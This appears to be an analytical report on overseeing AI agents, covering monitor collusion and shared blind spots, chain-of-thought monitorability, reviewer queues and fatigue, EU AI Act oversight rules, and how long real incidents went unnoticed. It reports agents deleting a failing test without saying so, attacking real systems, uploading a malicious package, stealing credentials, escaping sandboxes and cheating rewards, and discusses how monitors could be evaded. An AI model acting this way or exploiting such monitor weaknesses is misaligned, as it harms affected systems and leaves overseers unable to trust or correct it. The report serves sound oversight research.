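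The two sides are partly worried about different kinds of harm. Suppose the strongest model catches 95% of harmful runs when it reports honestly, and a weaker trusted model catches 70%. Suppose also that out of 1,000 harmful runs, 990 are ordinary failures and 10 are sabotage by an agent that a copy of itself, acting as the monitor, would protect.

| Monitor | Ordinary failures caught, of 990 | Sabotage caught, of 10 |
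|---|---|---|
| Strongest model alone | About 940 | 0 |
| Weaker trusted model alone | About 690 | 7 |
| Both, with a flag from either one enough | At least 940 | 7 |

The strongest model catches about 240 more harmful runs in total than the weaker model, but none of the sabotage. The 7 probably overstates how well the weaker model would do, since a saboteur would tend to choose actions that a weak monitor can't follow.

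The zero in the table can matter even though current models are unlikely to be scheming, because the relevant probability is the chance that the monitor would protect the agent *if* the agent were committing sabotage. When both are copies of one model, that chance could be high even if sabotage is very rare. With these figures, the weaker model catches more sabotage once the chance exceeds 26% (1 − 70 ÷ 95).

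Using both looks best in the table, but the older model is worth adding only if it is different enough. Another participant in the exchange noted that OpenAI makes its "mini" models by distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, and that this might pass on the larger model's misalignment. The same person doubted that older models would be cheaper, because GPT-4 costs more per token than the GPT-5 models. Successive releases can also be related. For example, Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones.

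### Whether models go easy on themselves

A model can be too lenient towards its own work without intending to deceive. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions presented either as material from the user in a new conversation or as something the model had just done itself. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

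In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated whether they were correct. When the models gave their ratings in a new conversation, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when they rated the fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 in the same response. In another setting, this bias toward their own work made models five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted unsafe instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently help.

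This is a good argument against asking an agent to check its own work in the same conversation, but a much weaker one against OpenAI's monitor, which is a separate copy that reads the session afterwards. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written the action did not by itself cause the bias. Similarly, Anthropic found that when Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were told they were grading their own outputs, they showed effectively no preference for them, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one.

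Developers could easily overlook the bias because it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. A self-checking agent might therefore do well on a fixed set of test transcripts but worse on its own work.

### Two monitors with the same blind spots

Even an honest monitor can share the agent's faults. If the monitor had been another copy of Claude Mythos 5, it might have found the agent's claims about being in a simulation just as convincing as the agent did. A different model might have doubted them, which is a reason to combine monitors.

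Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful runs, and the company follows up when either one raises a flag. If their errors are independent, both miss only 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful runs. If they miss exactly the same runs, they still miss 10% together and the second monitor adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × the correlation between their misses:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful runs that both miss |
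|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, together they may flag up to 0.2%. A company willing to accept that many false alarms could instead lower a single monitor's threshold. Under the earlier assumption of bell-shaped scores, that monitor would then catch about 93% of harmful runs. Two independent monitors would catch 99%, but two with a correlation of 0.5 would catch only 94.5%, which hardly justifies adding the second.

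*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If two models with the same accuracy actually match on 91%, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%. For two monitors that each catch 90% of harmful runs, this score equals the correlation in the table. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

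They used CAPA to test whether judge models favour models similar to themselves. They gave 39 models the same 8,707 questions in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models resemble good judges more, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

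They also compared 130 models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If a company replaces its monitors with more capable ones, their misses may therefore overlap more, even though each monitor misses fewer cases.

Kim and colleagues found the same trend in a larger set of models later in 2025. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a 349-model leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. With other factors held constant, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Buying a monitor from another developer may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap in errors.

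*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows how this can cause a majority vote to fail. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

A company can investigate whenever any one monitor raises a flag, instead of having the monitors vote. This would catch problems that only one monitor notices, but the false alarms would add up. Fifteen monitors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless runs could together flag up to 1.5% of them, or 150,000 out of 10 million.

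All of this evidence on shared errors comes from exam-style questions, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed a correlation rather than a cause. Monitors that read agents' trajectories might share more or fewer errors. A company can find out by giving both monitors the same harmful test transcripts and counting how many both miss.

### How long the chain of thought will help

Access to the agent's chain of thought can make up for some of a monitor's weakness. A weak monitor may not be able to work out why an agent changed a line of code, but it may understand the agent's own explanation.

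That explanation may be incomplete. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model describes its reasoning fully and accurately, and it cites studies in which models left out important unflattering information. More narrowly, it claims that Opus 4.6 has to write down a plan if the plan needs many steps that build on each other, because the model can do only a little reasoning between one word and the next.

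When Anthropic replaced a model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so the exact wording didn't contain hidden information that it needed. Without any written reasoning, it could solve only about half of the problems that take a person around three minutes. A complicated plan for sabotage would therefore probably leave traces in the written reasoning. A simple decision might not, and a monitor's decision to give one low score is about as simple as a decision can be.

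A further reason for optimism came in March 2026. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and that the models couldn't reliably follow them. Williams relied on the same point when asked how OpenAI knew that its monitor would withstand deliberate evasion. He replied that a model would first have to work out how to evade the monitor, and that the monitor should be able to detect that planning.

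That reply is less convincing now. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers had known this could happen. In mid-2025 several of them, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

Training that rewards good-looking reasoning could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and so could changes in how models work. Astra uses looped Transformers, which let a model run its computations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This could let later models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further,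 until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

If agents' reasoning became unreadable, weaker monitors would probably lose the most effectiveness, because a stronger model can infer more from actions alone. Developers would then have to rely more on their strongest models as monitors, whose honesty would be harder to check because their own reasoning would be unreadable too.

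## What happens when people review the flags

Unless a system stops agents by itself, a flag does nothing about harm until somebody decides what to do with it.

### From the queue to a decision

The deleted test might reach a reviewer as one line in a queue, with a score of 6 out of 10 and a label such as "unreported deletion". Reviewers start with triage, deciding which flags to read first. A case is more urgent if it has a high score, if the agent is still running, if the agent has access to something valuable, or if nobody could undo the damage. The deleted test would rank fairly low, since the run is over and the project's history probably still contains the old file.

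Triage also includes grouping flags from the same incident. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent had triggered one flag, a reviewer spending ten minutes per flag would have needed about 117 hours to review that single incident.

The reviewer then reads the record around the flagged action. Judging some cases takes specialist knowledge. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, if the monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to work out whether the agent made a defensible judgment about a client or a discriminatory one, which takes more than experience in sorting alerts.

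Reviewers can also accept the agent's own explanation too quickly. In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation to explain why Claude had attacked real targets. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims from Claude's account alone. When researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool results one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

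A reviewer may therefore do better to look at the actions and results first, note what they seem to show, and only then read the agent's reasoning. That reasoning can mislead automated reviewers too. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The reviewer then dismisses the flag or escalates it. A dismissal can mean that the monitor was wrong, or that it was right about what happened but the action was acceptable. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21. Many of the alarms that practitioners described as false were what the paper calls benign triggers, where the tool had correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. If a company records both kinds of dismissal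 as "false alarm", it may later tune its monitor to ignore behaviour that the monitor was right to detect.

If the reviewer escalates, somebody with the authority to act has to respond, and stopping the agent may be easier than repairing the damage. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to access a security vendor's database. Ending the run at that point wouldn't have removed the package, cleaned the 15 systems or replaced the stolen credentials.

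### How queues limit escalation

Suppose one reviewer takes ten minutes per flag on average, and so can clear six an hour. In the simplest queueing model, flags arrive at random, review times vary widely around their average, and the reviewer takes flags in order of arrival. The average time from a flag's arrival to a decision is then:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (flags the reviewer can clear per hour − flags arriving per hour)

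| Flags arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 4.5 | 75% | 40 minutes | 47% |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes | 74% |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 95% |

These are long-run averages, so a single shift could go much better or worse. The delay grows steeply because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a cluster of flags. Real flags probably cluster more than the model assumes, since one faulty instruction can affect many agents at once. At more than six flags an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

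OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to clear a serious alarm, which would be hard to do with an ordinary queue. A separate queue for urgent cases helps a lot. If a tenth of the 5.4 flags an hour are urgent and the reviewer always takes those next, urgent flags get a decision in about 20 minutes on average, while the rest take 109 minutes instead of 100. But this depends on somebody, usually a machine, having labelled the urgent cases correctly. Sharing a queue between reviewers also shortens the wait. If two reviewers each receive 5.4 flags an hour, the average time to a decision is 100 minutes when they work separately and about 53 minutes when they draw from a single queue.

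A company whose queue is still too long can hire reviewers, raise the alarm threshold or spend less time on each flag. At 5.4 flags an hour, cutting the review from ten minutes to five reduces the average time from 100 minutes to nine. A manager who sees only the waiting times would call this a great improvement, even if the reviewer has started approving cases without understanding them.

### Fifty trajectories a week

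Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update describes how its offline monitoring narrows the flags down to a number that people can read. One monitor, which reads only what the agent writes, flags 1.2% of the internal traffic it covers. Further automated steps filter out common kinds of false alarm, and a tool that summarizes other summaries picks out the most concerning actions. Researchers then read on the order of 50 trajectories a week and escalate them where needed.

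The August 2026 Risk Report gives about the same number, according to ai.rud.is. Based on the weekly total that Mint reported, people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

The researchers read a fairly constant number of cases each week, which suggests that the number depends more on their time than on the amount of suspicious behaviour. In a quiet week they may read 50 harmless trajectories, and in a week with 80 serious cases at least 30 would have to wait or go unread, unless the company made an exception. At half an hour each, 50 trajectories take 25 hours, less than one full-time job, so Anthropic could presumably read several times as many. The benefit would depend on whether the next 50 in the ranking contain anything serious, which Anthropic could find out by reading them for a few weeks.

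The choice of cases also depends on the summaries, which can lose important details just as ledgers can.

### What reviewers miss

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

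Experts also miss more when what they're looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

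These miss rates come from image searches, so they shouldn't be expected to carry over exactly to reading transcripts. If they did, they would change the choice of alarm threshold. In the earlier example of 100 harmful trajectories among 10 million, the monitor flagged 90 of them at a precision of about 1%, or 74 at a precision of 7% with a stricter threshold. Reviewers who missed 30% of the harmful cases in the first set would recognise 63. If they missed 16% in the second set, they would recognise 62, with 9,000 fewer false alarms to read. Reviewers would therefore recognise only one fewer harmful case with the stricter threshold, even though the monitor flagged 16 fewer.

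Large numbers of alerts can also make people stop responding. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The burnout figure doesn't measure how many real attacks analysts miss as a result.

A better measurement comes from medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders and warnings in patients' electronic records. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further, but workload itself had no detectable effect. This suggests that, in agent monitoring, merging repeated flags from one run could help more than reducing reviewers' other duties.

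Reviewers can also trust a machine too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A reviewer who opens a case and immediately sees the monitor's note "probably harmless clean-up" may be swayed in the same way.

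### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

At Anthropic, reviewers made the opposite error and overruled monitors that were right. The monitors checked training environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic reward. They looked for environments where a model could get the reward by cheating, because training on those may teach it to cheat. A person had to decide on each environment they flagged.

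In its post of 31 August, Anthropic writes that this system was under strain by spring 2026 because the company was building environments faster than it could check them, and problems were piling up faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards for cheating and broken tasks, and put them back into use only once they were fixed.

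Even so, reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false positives, and these stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise.

Wrongly dismissing a flag could have serious consequences. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that monitoring or quality review had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. A few wrongly dismissed flags would expose an ordinary model to far fewer such environments, and Anthropic's production models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. But the company suspects that gaps in its quality control may have contributed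 to its real incidents.

Stricter criteria should reduce wrong dismissals, but they make every dismissal slower. A reviewer who has to write down evidence that an environment is sound may take 20 minutes instead of five. If the number of flags stays the same, the company will have to add reviewers or let the queue grow. Better precision would help without slowing reviewers down, which is probably why Anthropic is pursuing it alongside stricter criteria.

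### When the amount of work doubles

Code review is the largest natural experiment in what people do when AI produces more work than they have time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

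Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and review changed a great deal:

| Share of code changes with... | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
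| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose much faster than the percentage did, because the volume also grew. Of every 100 changes in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved silently, but they seem unlikely to have found time to read twice as much with the same care.

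The usual quality measures didn't get worse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain. These measures are even less reassuring for monitoring, because developers don't reverse sabotage they haven't noticed.

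*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that this can go on for a long time before a failure gets through. The software company would fit this description. But it is only one company, with generous AI budgets and a public output target, which may have encouraged quick approvals.

Public projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and this rate stayed roughly constant. The median gap between these changes and those with detectable AI use was 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed it. The rate fell below 30% for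 "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI for code review. Many used it to understand a change, which saves time but may leave the reviewer relying on another model's summary of the code. The paper's interviews suggest that growing volume leads people to use AI review, rather than AI review creating the volume.

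### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

The evidence so far is about people with too many cases, too few real problems to find, or misleading advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using and supervising AI gradually destroys the abilities needed to supervise it.

The argument is that people who supervise the agents they use stop paying close attention, because they have to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of the agent's steps and approve one request after another. They also lose practice because they do less of the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it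 fails.

If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Those plans would make careful review even less likely.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. Decades of research support the claim that people monitor automation poorly, and the mammography experiment fits it well. There is less evidence of lasting skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about supervising agents. Some of their other evidence is personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. They report no experiment of their own, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility.

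Stronger evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres began using an AI tool to find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a change in workload may explain part of the fall. Ancker and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time.

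None of these studies tested people whose job is to review flags from AI agents. He and colleagues measured reviewers' workload and behaviour but not their skill, so the extra silent approvals could come from people who no longer understand the code or from people who have no time. Adding reviewers would solve only the shortage of time. To find out which problem it has, a company could give experienced reviewers some cases with known answers every few months, with no time limit, and track how many they get right.

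Mitchell and colleagues expect three objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem, and that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. On adaptation, they reply that a search engine leaves the user to judge the results, whereas an agent acts and asks for permission, which demands much more attention. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. They partly accept the point about tools, though no interface can give a tired reviewer a break. On alignment, they reply that nobody has shown such agents exist, and that today's rules require oversight anyway.

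They propose a long list of remedies, for developers and for the organisations that use agents. Several would suit a team that reviews flags:

- Reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation.
- The organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and gives reviewers a break or more training if they don't.
- It watches for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
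- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Nobody reviews work whose approval benefits them, and nobody has a target for the number of cases they close.

The evidence for these practices varies. Planted errors could help with attention as well as measurement, because they give reviewers something to find more often. If one of 50 trajectories is harmful, adding five constructed ones raises the share worth catching from 2% to 11%. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced later misses of rare ones. Rotation has some support from Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), who found that people who briefly took a monitoring task back from an automated system were better at noticing its failures afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues admit that tracking reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance,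 and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure rather than read carefully. Nobody has tested all these practices together on teams that oversee agents.

Remedies that slow reviewers down also need spare capacity. In the queueing example with 5.4 flags an hour, lengthening the average review from 10 to 11 minutes increases the average time to a decision from 100 minutes to over 18 hours. With three flags an hour, the same extra minute increases it from 20 minutes to about 24. If a company adds such checks to an already full queue, its reviewers will probably skip them.

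### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These rules would generally cover an agent that assesses a bank customer's creditworthiness, but not an ordinary coding agent.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

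- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the law generally also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

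These duties address many of the right problems, including automation bias by name. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or reading time, and no limit on cases per reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for describing what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether they realistically can. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the overseer could still face twice as many decisions as they had time to consider. Regulators have some room to object to that under the word "effectively" and the duty to provide support, but it's not yet clear how strictly they will read either.

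Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

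## Checking before an action or after it

A reviewer who can stop an agent can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet, so a flag's value depends on when it arrives. A middle option between blocking checks and after-the-fact review is to have a monitor read along while the agent works and interrupt it only when the monitor finds a problem.

A monitor that checks earlier has less evidence to use. A blocking check would probably have let the agent delete the failing test, unless the check was strict enough to stop many ordinary deletions too. A monitor running alongside the agent could at least have detected that the agent moved on without writing a replacement.

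### Harm done at once and harm that grows

A simple model helps to show when an early check is worth having:

loss = L + hT

L is the harm the action does immediately, h is the harm it adds every hour, and T is the detection lag in hours. In the model, whoever discovers the harm stops it immediately.

Suppose an agent enters wrong prices in an online shop, and the shop loses $100 an hour until someone notices. The loss is $50 if a reviewer notices after half an hour, and $24,000 if nobody notices for ten days (240 hours). Now suppose an agent emails customer records to the wrong person, which costs $100,000 immediately and $100 an hour after that. The loss is $124,000 if nobody notices for ten days, but it is still $100,050 if a reviewer notices after half an hour, because nobody can take the records back.

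Monitors also miss cases. Suppose a blocking check catches 70% of these actions and a later review, which has more to read, catches 90% of them within half an hour. People discover the rest after ten days. The average loss per harmful action, in rounded figures, is then:

| Safeguard | Wrong prices | Leaked records |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $124,000 |
| Blocking check | $7,200 | $37,200 |
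| Later review | $2,400 | $102,400 |
| Both | $730 | $30,700 |

Later review does better on the wrong prices, where catching more cases matters more than catching them half an hour sooner. It hardly helps with the leaked records. Even if it caught every leak, it would do worse than a blocking check that caught only 20% of them. The last row assumes, optimistically, that the two checks miss cases independently.

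### The price of making agents wait

A blocking check delays harmless actions as well as harmful ones. If each check takes two seconds and agents take a million actions a day, the waiting time is:

- checking every action: 1,000,000 × 2 seconds = about 556 agent-hours a day
- checking the riskiest 1%: 10,000 × 2 seconds = about 5.6 agent-hours a day

An agent-hour is one hour of one agent's time. The relative size of a 556 agent-hour delay depends on how fast the agents work. If each action takes a minute, a million actions take nearly 16,700 agent-hours and the checks add 3.3%, but at five seconds per action they add 40%.

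People using an agent interactively would notice the delay sooner. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, for instance because it has finished or has a question. At an average of around ten actions per prompt, a two-second check before each action would add about 20 seconds. The comparison is rough because the 45 seconds is a median from one study and the ten actions are an average from another.

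False alarms add to the delay. If the check wrongly stops 0.1% of a million harmless actions a day, and each stopped agent waits 20 minutes for a person, that adds another 333 agent-hours a day. At the same false alarm rate, checking only the riskiest 1% of actions adds 3.3 agent-hours.

A company can still check every action before it runs, as Anthropic already does on its main internal platform. But these checks have to be fast and raise few false alarms, which limits how thorough they can be. The company can add a slower blocking check for the few actions that could immediately do serious damage.

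The slower check causes less waiting if the monitor reads along while the agent works and the agent pauses only before steps that can't be undone. If the monitor is ten seconds behind when the agent reaches such a step, the agent waits ten seconds while the monitor reads the rest of what led up to it.

### Which actions can be undone

To use blocking checks selectively, a company has to sort actions before they run. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes looking at the stakes, how easily somebody could reverse the action, and what the agent's design enables it to do. Its examples of irreversible actions include starting a financial transaction, deleting or overwriting data, and sending a message. Actions in a sandbox or test environment count as reversible. An agent that picks its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions needs closer monitoring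 than one that follows a fixed routine. The paper recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure.

The type of action is only a rough guide to whether it can be reversed. For example, a deleted file can be restored if the project's history contains a copy, but otherwise the deletion is permanent. Partnership on AI classifies some actions taken through other companies' services as only conditionally reversible.

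An action is reversible in practice only if somebody detects it in time to undo it. If a storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, somebody can restore a file after a review that takes half an hour, but not after one that takes three months. A company that classes deletions as reversible because backups exist should also know how quickly it usually discovers a bad deletion.

Companies can lengthen that period. If the mail system holds each of an agent's emails for an hour, a review that takes half an hour can stop a bad one, and so works as a blocking check. An hour's delay would be fine for a newsletter but not for a reply to a customer who is waiting.

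In Anthropic's study, Claude classified 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through the company's public API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models). Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, blocking only irreversible actions until they are checked would mean 8,000 checks and about 4.4 agent-hours of waiting for a million daily actions.

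The 0.8% is an estimate with several weaknesses. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications, which they validated against internal data where possible. They saw each tool call on its own and often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, and the share could be much higher for agents that handle payments or customer service. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026.

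Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, many runs can include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 40 actions would have a 27% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the share of runs that include one lower.

Missing an irreversible action is worse than wrongly marking a reversible one as irreversible. If the sorter misses 10% of the 8,000 irreversible actions, 800 a day run without being checked first. If it finds them all but also wrongly marks 1% of the other actions as irreversible, the only effects are about 5.5 more agent-hours of waiting and a few more false alarms. It therefore makes sense to mark doubtful actions as irreversible.

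### People as blocking checks

In Claude Code's default settings, the user has to approve each action before Claude takes it. Many people stop doing this as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to move from checking each action beforehand to watching Claude as it works.

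On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product, so it benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on tired reviewers supports its conclusion. The argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, because even a user who is watching closely can't undo an email by interrupting after it has been sent. Under 1% of actions are irreversible, so approving each of those would be far less tiring than approving everything.

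Claude also sometimes stops on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. These stops are useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

### How long known cases went unnoticed

OpenAI's March system reviewed each internal coding session within 30 minutes of it ending, and Tarre reports that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before actions run. The lag in most known incidents is far longer. Two of the longest lags come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from an OpenAI agent's breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. The UK AI Security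 Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a lag of days.

| Case | Time from action to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on the live internet during training, September 2026 | 15 minutes | A monitor flagged it |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents, March 2026 | Target: within 30 minutes of the session's end | Automatic review |
| Meta agent exposing internal data, March 2026 | 2 hours | Srikumar and Nguyen don't say |
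| Agents acting outside an AISI hacking test, 25–28 July 2026 | Up to 3 days | Security alert about unusual outgoing data |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | About 8 weeks | Review of old runs after the Hugging Face attack |
| Three breaches in Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Review of old runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth Anthropic breach, January 2026 | About 7 months | Preparing transcripts for METR |

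The lags of weeks and months come from reviews of old runs, and they depend on when somebody decided to start the review. Anthropic had identified all three breaches by the day after it started its review. If OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a month later, Anthropic's lag would presumably have been a month longer, even though the transcripts were already in storage.

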